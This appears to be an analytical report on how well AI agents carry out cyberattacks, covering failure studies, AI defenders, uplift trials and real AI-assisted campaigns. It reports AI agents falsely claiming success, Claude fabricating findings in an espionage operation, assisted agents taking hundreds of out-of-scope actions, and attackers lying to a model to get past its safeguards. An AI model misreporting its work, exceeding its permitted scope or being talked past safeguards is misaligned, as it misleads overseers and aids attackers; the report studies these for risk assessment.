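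It is also unclear whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so 50% would become 25%. This model fitted METR's tasks, some of which involved cybersecurity, about as well as METR's own curve did. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

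Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's finding that success rates on long tasks fall more slowly than a constant risk of failure would predict. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

Zhao objects that the data can't support this conclusion either. If half the tasks are easy, half are hard, and the risk of failure within each task is constant, nearly all the successes on long tasks will come from the easy half. The average success rate will therefore fall slowly even though no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Zhao proves that METR's type of curve can never rule out a risk that rises during each task.

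Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder when they belong to a longer task. A small model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer fed into the next. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs, but in 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step problem. A second small model showed a larger drop at 48 and 96 steps.

The probability p can therefore depend on n, which the formula doesn't allow for. Most of the drop in Qwen's accuracy seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A long attack also gives a model more and more text to read, so its accuracy might drop in a similar way, but arithmetic problems can't show that it does.

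### Failing before the skill is needed

When an agent gets stuck early in an attack, we learn little about whether it has the skills that later steps require. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built tasks with checkpoints to distinguish agents that lacked a skill from agents that never got the chance to use it.

The main task tests whether an agent can retain information. The agent explores several services until it finds a randomly generated value, carries out 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then must use the value to get the final result. It passes a checkpoint only if the evidence appears in its output, so attempting the right action isn't enough.

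Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. Flash failed mostly because it never found the value it was supposed to remember, rather than because it forgot it. It found the value in only 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of them.

In the transcripts, Flash kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been looking through the others. Shao and colleagues tested whether this explained its failures, using 92 new versions of the task, each with 8 intermediate actions. They ran each version once with a helpful message, once with an empty message and once with no message.

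The helpful message identified the web services and the remote login service, but not where the value was or how to use it. The empty message had the same length and arrived at the same point, but contained no useful information. Comparing the two separates the effect of the information from the effect of being interrupted. Technical faults spoiled five of the runs with the empty message, leaving 87 valid pairs.

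Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Gemini 3.7 Flash without changing the messages, the task or the analysis:

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid pairs | 87 | 91 |
| Found the value, helpful message | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Found the value, empty message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Finished the task, helpful message | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Finished the task, empty message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
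| Finished after finding the value, all conditions | 97.6% | 36.1% |

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash strongly support the explanation. The two messages led to different outcomes in 32 pairs, and the helpful one did better in 29 of them. Counting the five spoiled runs as all successes or all failures would not change the conclusion. The helpful message's benefit was somewhat smaller when compared with no message, since about 72% of the runs without a message found the value. Once the model found the value, it nearly always finished, so its main problem was search rather than memory.

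The effect reversed with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The outcomes differed in 20 pairs, and the empty message did better in 19 of them. The newer model hardly needed help to find the value, and the advice that had helped its predecessor made it less likely to find it. It then usually failed at a stage that had been easy for the older model. Its final success rate was also lower with the helpful message, though that difference could be due to chance.

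A diagnosis of one model's failures may therefore not apply to the next model, even on the same task. Shao and colleagues did not establish why Gemini 3.7 Flash failed later on. The test capped each response at 1,024 tokens and ended a run after 12 consecutive formatting or protocol errors. These limits might have suited the older model better, but the researchers did not test this.

These percentages come from small models on artificial tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a leading model would complete an attack. Shao and colleagues' other tasks also show how easily a test can fail to measure what it was meant to. One was meant to compare how agents respond to repeated ambiguous results, but none of the 20 runs reached a second one. In another, agents succeeded less often when they had to remember a secret for longer, but the longer version also added a search. All five agents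 found the secret in that version, and the three that failed did so at the added search.

### Knowledge, search, memory and judgement

In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of failed attacks by cause. They tested three penetration-testing systems, each with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, on 20 known flaws. They told the agent which flaw to use, made three attempts with each combination of system, model and flaw, and read all 360 transcripts. Only 69 attempts succeeded.

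The table groups their nine causes of failure under broader headings. An attempt could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Kind of failure | Cause | Share of 291 failed attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Could not turn the known flaw into a working exploit | 80.8% |
| Knowledge | Connected the flaw to the wrong part of the target | 42.6% |
| Tools | Assumed that missing software or files were available | 56.4% |
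| Tools | Used a suitable tool incorrectly | 39.9% |
| Search | Drifted away from the relevant route | 56.0% |
| Memory | Repeated a failed action in the same attempt | 66.7% |
| Memory | Repeated a failed approach from another attempt | 35.7% |
| Judgement | Applied the wrong standard of success | 49.8% |
| Judgement | Got partway but did not obtain the required proof | 7.9% |

Attempts failed most often because agents had trouble applying knowledge they already had. They often recognised the flaw but could not adapt what they knew to the target. Yu and colleagues also recorded the stage where each attempt mainly broke down. They placed 39% of failures at confirming where the target was vulnerable, 35% at triggering the exploit, and only 4% at checking the result.

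The categories involve some interpretation. Two researchers labelled the transcripts separately and agreed about 85% of the time, and a third helped settle the disagreements. It is also questionable to call it a memory failure when an agent repeats an approach from another attempt, because the attempts were run independently. These repeats are better evidence that failures are correlated. The best combination succeeded in 31.7% of single attempts. If the tasks were equally difficult and the attempts statistically independent, it would have solved 68% of the tasks within three attempts, but it solved only 50%.

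#### Longer attacks put more strain on planning

Yu and colleagues' tasks each involved a single flaw, so they leave out much of what makes an attack long. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed attempts at tasks of different lengths and attributed 42% to gaps in tools or knowledge and 58% to problems with planning and memory.

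The main cause of failure changed as attacks got longer. On web challenges that usually took one to three steps, 68% of failures came from gaps in tools or knowledge. On a five-machine network where attacks took five to ten steps, 79% came from problems with planning and memory. An agent on the network might find a password and lose track of it before it was needed, or complete the stages without connecting them.

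Deng and colleagues argue that these planning failures have largely the same cause in every model, which is that agents can't judge how difficult a route will be. That was a reasonable reading of their results, in which no existing system compromised more than two of the five machines, but it looks too strong now that Mythos Preview has completed 32 steps. GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests recovery from intermediate failures.

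#### Search can fail in opposite ways

Deng and colleagues attributed 16% of failures to committing to one route too early and 12% to a poor balance between exploring and attacking. Some agents keep exploring without ever attacking.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily help. *CTFExplorer* (2026) reports that one GPT-5.2 setup used an average of 1.2 agents on each entry point it solved and 4.3 on each dead end. Harder entry points would attract more agents anyway, so these averages don't prove that the extra effort was wasted. But the additional agents often repeated the same kind of exploration, much as agents in AgentCyberRange kept returning to machines with no exploitable weakness.

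Sometimes an agent looks in the right place but doesn't understand what it finds. *Reveree* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at reverse engineering competition challenges. The attempts began similarly, but 76% of the successful ones identified the program's algorithm, compared with 46% of the failed ones. Comprehension seems to have been the main obstacle, although nearly half of the failed attempts got past it.

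#### Memory and judgement are hard to separate

When an agent ignores something important, the transcript may not show whether the agent forgot it or never recognised it. In one case from *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026), the flag appeared in the middle of a long output. The model's summary mentioned only that it had collected some settings, so the agent didn't realise it had already succeeded. Failing to recognise the flag also led to a memory failure, because the flag was missing from the notes the agent used afterwards.

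Newer models seem better at learning from failed actions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, reports that a later model adapted to its mistakes much more often than a GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat them. Yu and colleagues found less consistent progress. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1, the share of failed attempts with repeated mistakes fell from 76% to 39% in one system but rose from 52% to 82% in another. In the second system, GPT-5.1 failed less often, but the number of failed attempts with repeated mistakes still rose from 29 to 37 out of 60 total attempts.

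Errors of judgement are easier to count because a tester can compare what an agent reported with what it did. Yu and colleagues' systems reported 132 successes, but the researchers confirmed only 69. Some agents mistook an error message for success, and others guessed the answer or reached it by an invalid route.

How often a system applied the wrong standard of success depended heavily on its scaffold. With GPT-5.1, one system did so in 90% of its failed attempts and another in only 7%. Part of the difference may be because a person ran the second system's commands and returned the results.

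Agents also sometimes think a step has failed when it has succeeded. *Staying on the Attack Path* describes agents that had gained access to a machine but didn't realize it, and took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the attempt.

### How an attempt ended is not always why it failed

Some studies count how failed attempts ended. Of the 852 failures in *Reveree*, 50% exhausted their budget, 25% gave up and 19% reached a limit on planning rounds. Of the 2,866 failed attempts at competition challenges in *CTFusion* (2026), 45% reached the cost limit, 30% were suspended and 24% gave up.

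An agent that ran out of budget may have been close to a solution or stuck in a loop, so these figures can't show how many failures a larger budget would have prevented. They also depend on when each agent tends to stop. In *Reveree*, Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, so few of them count as budget failures, but it may have given up on problems that other agents worked on until their budgets ran out.

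Some apparent failures have nothing to do with the agent. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 100 attempts by each of four models. Outages in the service that supplied the model interrupted 39 of Claude Sonnet's attempts, and it succeeded in the other 61. An earlier analysis had mistaken outages for refusals. By contrast, a Qwen model succeeded in 25 attempts and wrongly declared the attack complete in 52. Bugs in a test can also make an agent look less capable than it is, which is partly why AISI reads transcripts as well as counting successes.

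None of these failure studies covers the Astra models or Mythos Preview, and Irregular's assessment doesn't break down GPT-6 Astra's failures on CyScenarioBench by cause. Given the reversal between the two Gemini models, it would be risky to assume that Astra fails for the same reasons as GPT-5.1.

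## What changes when the target is defended?

In most of these studies nobody was trying to stop the agents, so they failed through their own mistakes. A real target may have people who watch for intruders, which makes noisy actions risky. A thousand failed logins, which only use up tokens in an undefended test, may lead someone on a watched network to disconnect the machine the agent is working from.

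Defenders also change the network during the attack. A stolen password may stop working, or a machine may go offline, so an agent's notes from an hour ago can be wrong.

Both effects make retrying less useful. Five independent attempts at a 30% success rate give an 83% chance of at least one success. If each failure also carried a 50% risk that defenders would lock the attacker out permanently, that chance would fall to 46%.

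### Hardening, automated controls and active response

"Defended" can refer to several kinds of protection. Hardening means making a system more difficult to attack before anyone tries, for example by installing updates, replacing default passwords or limiting which machines can reach each other. Automated controls react to an attack according to preset rules, such as blocking an address after ten failed logins. Active response requires a person or an AI agent to work out what an alert means and act on it. In many organisations, a team called a security operations centre monitors alerts and responds to them.

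For the document service, fixing the file-reading flaw would be hardening. A rule that cuts off anyone who downloads hundreds of files a minute would be an automated control. An analyst disabling the employee's account after noticing a strange login would be active response.

In April, AISI said it planned to add monitoring, endpoint detection (software that looks for attacks on individual machines) and real-time response to its ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Zero Energy range had hardening and automated endpoint protection but no active response. AISI's search of its own cloud platform showed whether alerting systems would detect an agent, but not whether anyone would have stopped it in time.

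### AI attackers against AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested active response by putting AI defenders on simulated networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

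On two of the networks, the attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags. The researchers tried defending one machine, defending every machine separately, and giving one defender control of the whole network. The other two networks were professional training exercises, one simulating a company and the other a military intelligence scenario. In these exercises, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and administrator passwords. The score was the number of machines the attacker took over.

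| Network | Defence | Attacker's result | Share of undefended result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 machines | None | 6 flags | 100% |
| 6 machines | One machine defended | 4 flags | 67% |
| 6 machines | Whole network defended | 0 flags | 0% |
| 30 machines | None | 20 flags | 100% |
| 30 machines | One machine defended | 18–21 flags | 90–105% |
| 30 machines | Whole network defended | 0 flags | 0% |
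| Company exercise | None | 11 machines | 100% |
| Company exercise | Opus 4.6 | 6 machines | 55% |
| Company exercise | alias2-mini | 11 machines | 100% |
| Military exercise | None | 16 machines | 100% |
| Military exercise | Either model | 0 machines | 0% |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results as defenders reducing attackers' success *to* 0–55%. The 55% comes from the company exercise, where the attacker took 6 machines with a defender present and 11 without one. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, misreports this as a reduction *by* 0–55%, which makes the defenders seem much less effective.

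Even the original range covers only the best defence on each network. Across all the setups, the attacker achieved anywhere from nothing to slightly more than it did unopposed.

#### Why the results vary so much

The share of the network that defenders covered explained much of the variation. Defending one machine out of 30 made almost no difference, because other machines had the same weaknesses.

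The defender's decisions also mattered. In the company exercise, Opus 4.6 changed passwords across the network, and the attack took about 12 hours instead of 4. But Opus left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, so the attacker could still take control. alias2-mini noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus took about two hours. But alias2-mini didn't change any passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own machine.

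In the military exercise, the two defenders got the same score for different reasons. Opus detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The other defender, alias2-mini, put firewall rules on the wrong machine and never noticed the attack. The attacker still made no progress, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. That result supports hardening and automated controls but provides almost no evidence for active response.

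The perfect defences on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks also relied mostly on hardening. The defenders locked down the machines within about 15 minutes, while the unopposed attacker needed more than 20 to capture its first flag. On the 30-machine network, they made every server unreachable, which would presumably have shut out customers and staff too. The score depended only on captured flags, so the defenders were not penalised for this.

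#### How strong is the evidence?

Chance could account for much of the 55% figure. It compares a single defended run with the better of two undefended ones. In the other undefended run, the attacker also took only 6 machines, although crashes on some workstations held it back.

The military comparison also exaggerates the defenders' effect, because the attacker had more time when unopposed. It took 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions, whereas the defended runs ended after less than seven hours. In its first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours, the attacker took 3 machines, so a fall from 3 to none is a fairer estimate of the defenders' effect than a fall from 16 to none.

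The attacker was also easy to spot. The researchers had told it to stay quiet, but it still scanned the network and guessed passwords thousands of times. They acknowledge that their results therefore probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a more careful attacker.

Balassone and colleagues ran 20 more experiments on the company and military networks, again with Opus 4.6 attacking and a 30-minute head start for the defender. They counted all ten company runs as compromises, with losses of 2 to 12 machines, although the run with two losses met neither their definition of "compromised" nor that of "defended". On the military network, the defence held or the two sides reached a stalemate in all ten runs, though one attacker took two machines after the defender's session ended.

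Fast detection didn't reliably prevent losses. In the run with the fastest detection, after 8 minutes, the defender still lost all 12 machines. In three company runs, the defender never noticed the attacker. Changing passwords in advance seemed to help more, since the defender had done this in both of the company runs with the smallest losses.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout decided the outcome and that preparation mattered more than live detection. The conclusion about preparation fits their results, but the one about layout is too strong. The company network had default and reused passwords as well as a more open layout, so comparing it with the military network can't show how much each contributed.

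A competent team might gain much more from an early alert than these AI defenders did. The defenders often responded badly, and in 8 of the 10 company runs the attacker took over their own security software. We therefore can't conclude from their results that active response is generally of little use.

Neither study used Astra or Mythos Preview as the attacker, so the results may understate what current models can do against a defended network. Newer models should also make better defenders, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as AI improves. That is plausible, but every defended run used the same attacking model, so they have not shown that attackers and defenders improve at the same rate.

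### Is avoiding detection a separate skill?

Irregular's Atomic Challenges offer some evidence about newer models. The suite has 22 isolated tasks in three areas, one of which is evasion, broadly the ability to get past security tools or avoid their notice. These are the average success rates:

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
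| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra could complete all of the suite's tasks in the first two areas, but it failed about half the time at evasion, where it was hardly better than its predecessor. This supports the view that avoiding detection is partly a separate skill, which doesn't automatically improve when a model gets better at finding and exploiting flaws. It also suggests that tests without defenders leave out something that is difficult for Astra.

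The evidence is thin, though. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, and both unsolved tasks must have tested evasion, because it scored perfectly on everything else. If the suite is split roughly evenly between categories, about seven tasks test evasion, and Astra averaged about 73% on the five it solved at least once. Its 52% score on evasion may therefore depend heavily on two very hard tasks.

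The share of real attacks in which Astra would go unnoticed could be higher or lower than 52%. An intruder on a real network may have to avoid several security tools for many hours, which would lower its chances. But it can often choose a route that avoids the best-protected machines, and an alert that nobody reads won't expose it.

Astra also more than doubled Sol's average on CyScenarioBench despite its flat evasion score. The benchmark's environments can include monitoring that reacts to the agent, but Irregular hasn't published separate results for those scenarios, so the improvement may have come mostly from scenarios without it.

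### How well do real organisations respond?

Tests without defenders could overstate the threat to a well-run organisation, whose staff might remove the intruder within minutes. They could be fairly realistic, though, for an organisation that has security tools but nobody who acts on the alerts. Two exercises by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provide an example of each kind of organisation.

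CISA's human red team, which carries out authorised attacks, tested a water utility and a government services organisation at the same time. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) describes the methods as nearly identical. Starks's *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026) reports that the team gained initial access to both.

The utility's staff caught the break-in and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At the government organisation, false alarms buried the real alerts and nobody responded. It learned of the compromise only when CISA told it afterwards, according to Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026).

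The red team eventually gained full control of both organisations' networks, but the utility's defence still made a difference. GRC Report explains that the utility's quick response had forced CISA to switch to an assumed foothold, whereas a criminal would have had to break in again. Once the team was inside, the utility's staff caught only some of its activity.

AISI's ranges also start with access to the network, so they skip the stage at which the utility's staff did best. The results therefore probably overstate how easily a model could attack an organisation like the utility from outside. They are better evidence of what could happen after an intruder got past that stage, when even the utility's defence wasn't enough.

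A range without responders seems a reasonable approximation of the government organisation. The organisation's security tools raised alerts, but the attackers could continue unhindered. An AI agent as noisy as Opus 4.6 might also have gone unnoticed, even with no skill at evasion.

The attackers in these exercises were people, so the results show how defenders behave but not how well an AI agent would do against them. Two organisations are also too few to show how common each kind of response is. Both had asked CISA to test them, so they may have taken security more seriously than most. The government organisation's problems are unlikely to be unique, since *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) lists poor coordination between teams, technology sprawl and blind spots in cloud systems as serious obstacles to spotting and repelling attacks.

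## What do test results say about help to real attackers?

AISI's tests showed that the Astra models could compromise a network by themselves. The tests are weaker evidence of how much the models would help a criminal because, as Zorz points out, AISI did not measure that.

Researchers call this kind of help uplift, meaning how much more harm an attacker can do, or how much faster they can work, with an AI system than with the tools and help already available to them. Because attackers start with different tools and help, the same model can give one a great deal of uplift and another almost none.

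### Uplift depends on the attacker

Suppose an AI agent can exploit the document service's file-reading flaw in ten minutes. A novice who has never attacked anything could use it to carry out an attack they couldn't manage alone. A skilled criminal could do the same attack by hand in an afternoon, so the agent would save them most of that afternoon, which they could use to attack other companies. A state team with its own specialists would gain little from help with this flaw, but it might value an agent that could find an unknown flaw in a product its specialists have failed to break.

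Total harm from attacks depends on the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes, the share of attempts that succeed, and the damage each success causes. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the attempts each makes, harm would rise sixfold even if the success rate and the damage per success stayed the same. A benchmark mainly gives evidence about the success rate, and it shows how much AI changes that rate only if someone also measures what the same attackers achieve without AI.

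A model can therefore score high on a test and still add little to what attackers can already do. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 90% of the CVE-Bench flaws OpenAI tested it on, but a criminal who already has working code for most of them would gain little. A model that found a serious zero-day in one attempt out of twenty could help far more, because few attackers could find one at all.

People may also fail to use what a model knows. Language models do well on biology benchmarks, but in a randomised trial with 153 participants, 5.2% of the novices with a model completed a laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Hacking may be different, since an agent can run commands itself but can't do laboratory work by hand.

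### Can novices supply what an agent needs?

Novices need the most help, but there is a reasonable argument that they would gain little from AI agents. Agents do better when someone gives them a description of the flaw, a prepared environment and a foothold in the target. A novice doesn't know which description matters, can't repair a broken setup and has no access to the target.

This assumes both that agents need such support and that novices can't provide it. The main controlled test of novices is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half the participants had AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet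 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of the three end-to-end attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds.

These results don't rule out a substantial effect. If half of the participants were novices, only about 40 novices had AI, and the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be roughly 20 points either way. The harder chains are even less informative because nearly everyone failed them, and a completion rate doesn't measure whether AI helped people get part of the way.

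Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. If that is right, AI may increase the number of attackers more than it increases what each can finish. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

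Trials like this can miss some uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now show AI-written answers, and that people in the control group may use chatbots after hours or share information with other participants. These would tend to narrow the gap between the groups.

In Meta's study for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 employees, half of them offensive security experts, spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and the Llama 3 405B model. Testing the same people twice avoids differences between groups. But because everyone worked without the model first, practice or an easier second challenge could be mistaken for help from the model, and tiredness could hide any help it gave.

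#### The same challenges with newer agents

RAND's trial was out of date by the time it was published in May 2026. By then, RAND had tested Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, on the same challenges, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while the people in the trial had been given eight hours. The runs cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung.

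Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the retest can't show which change mattered more. A novice would benefit either way, because someone using an agent doesn't have to understand a chatbot's answer and turn it into the right command.

For targets like these, agents no longer need an expert to supply context. The remaining step is installing the software, and RAND points out that a chatbot can help with that. But no novices took part in the retest, and the targets were vulnerable systems that nobody was defending. One model also built on progress that a different model had left behind, so not every solution started from scratch.

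RAND infers that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. That seems right for exposed, unmonitored systems with well-known flaws. It is much less certain for an unfamiliar internal network, where someone may have to notice that the agent has wrongly reported success.

A hacking contest gives some evidence that expertise still matters. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempting 36 challenges over 72 hours. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams but weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial.

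Nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways from those that didn't, although Help Net Security calls the data "controlled". The less-skilled teams in a contest of professional-grade challenges may also know much more than RAND's novices did. AI could plausibly help a beginner complete an easy attack and still mislead a mediocre team on a hard one.

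### How much do skilled attackers gain?

The opposing argument is that an agent that usually fails could still be very useful to a skilled criminal who can supply what it lacks. Such a person could prepare the environment, recognise a false report of success and steer the agent away from a dead end. They could also choose poorly defended targets and accept failure against most of them.

A controlled study from November 2026 bears on the first part. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 penetration testers into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network, in which only the outer section was reachable from outside. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers also ran it once without a person:

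| Result | 20 testers without AI | 20 testers with AI | Agent alone, one run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Obtained findings on internal machines | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Total actions outside the permitted scope | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The difference on internal machines is large. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap of that size in only about 3 of every 1,000 such experiments. The AI help cost roughly $7.50 per participant, about 5% of what each was paid.

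Working alone, the agent scored higher than the average tester in both groups, but it never broke in. Judging it by score alone would have overestimated how far it could take an attack.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people and AI together made progress that was difficult for either alone. The study supports this well for people alone, but its evidence about the agent alone comes from a single run. Seven of the 20 assisted testers also obtained nothing on internal machines, so an agent that did as well alone as the assisted testers would still fail a single run about a third of the time.

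The transcripts are better evidence that human judgement helped. Without a human, the agent kept working on one application, where it found many flaws but no way into the internal network. When another agent stalled on the same application, its tester sent it to a different one, and the agent then got in. Another tester accepted the agent's assessment that no opportunities remained, and went no further. In nearly half of their 1,131 interventions, testers told the agent what to do next.

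Some of the agent's faults would matter less to a criminal. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers went outside the permitted scope, compared with two of the unassisted testers. That is serious in an authorised test, but a criminal isn't bound by a permitted scope, and straying would only make the attack somewhat easier to detect.

The best attackers may gain less from AI. A tester without AI scored highest, with 158, while the best score with AI was 135. One person's result can't settle this, since nobody knows how the same tester would have done with the agent. AI also seemed to narrow the routes people took. Of the 13 assisted testers who got inside, 12 went through the same application, so fixing it might have stopped most of them.

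RAND's trial and this study can't be combined to measure how uplift changes with skill. RAND tested mostly less experienced people, but it also used older models as chatbots and counted completed attack chains. Neither study included a state team, which has colleagues, time and private tools that a lone tester lacks.

### What has happened in real attacks?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a state team using AI, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and used Anthropic's Claude to carry out 80–90% of the operation.

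People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets and, according to Anthropic, approved the main escalations, such as the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and the choice of what data to take. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its findings. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

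The 80–90% figure measures how the work was divided, not how much the group gained. A state team could probably have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude, using more staff or more time. Claude mostly helped the group work faster and at larger scale, and the people who checked its claims had expertise that a novice lacks. But even a handful of intrusions may have been worth the effort, which supports the view that attackers can benefit from an unreliable model.

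#### The NCSC's reports in 2026

AI became better at finding software flaws during 2026. Martin (2026) wrote on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

The article also covers an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, for why AI would help attackers more than defenders. An exploit either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal. A defender has no such signal, and a mistaken action can take down the systems it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step. This explains well why automated attacks may spread faster, but it doesn't show that they will succeed against organisations with competent staff.

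On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by then.

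These forecasts describe capable attackers doing more of what they already do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise describes AI as unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that attackers were using software originally made for authorised testing, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such program.

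The November reports can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks. Some attackers may have switched tools. Martin's articles give no figures for either trend, so the size of the rise is unknown. The later report is still the strongest sign so far that AI gives real attackers something they want, since they have no reason to care about benchmark scores.

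The NCSC was cautious about the Zero Energy results in December, but KBY Technologies reports that it also called them "a significant step up in cyber capability" and said that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. The NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to fix what remains within hours rather than days. That advice makes sense if the immediate danger is faster exploitation of ordinary weaknesses.

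#### Easy targets and repeated failure

Field evidence supports the premise that attackers can choose easy targets. The NCSC found that even state-linked hacks often exploited flaws for which a fix was available but not installed. Scores on hardened targets are therefore a poor measure of how many organisations are at risk. However, attackers could already break into easy targets without AI, so AI mostly helps them find and attack more of these targets.

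How much repeated failure matters to attackers depends on what they want. A criminal who attacks 200 organisations, with a 2% chance of success against each, has a 98% chance of at least one success if the outcomes are independent. A state team that wants the files of one ministry can't switch to another target, and a failed attempt may alert the ministry.

The NCSC describes current AI-driven attacks as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be quieter. Noise matters most to spies who need to stay inside a network for months.

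### How much do safeguards and restricted access reduce the help?

How much a model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can get it to do. AISI measured capability with safeguards off. Safeguards and restricted access can limit attackers to much less than that.

Safeguards slowed people down in RAND's trial but didn't always stop them. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at some point, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial's low uplift therefore reflects safeguards as well as the models' skill, and a trial of models without refusals might have found more uplift. The results can't show how much more, because nobody used an unrestricted model.

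Determined attackers can get around these limits. The group in Anthropic's report got Claude to cooperate by lying about the purpose of the work. The NCSC says recent attacks cost little partly because capable open models are cheap and illegal resellers offer access to commercial ones. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because it would work on authorised tests without frequent safety interruptions. Their study found a large effect, which shows that a less restricted model can be useful even if it isn't the strongest available.

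Restrictions probably work better against casual attackers than against organised ones. Novices may give up after a few refusals or not know where to find another model. Skilled criminals and state teams can switch models or run one on their own machines. In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC considered it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of state and non-state groups the ability to break into computer systems.

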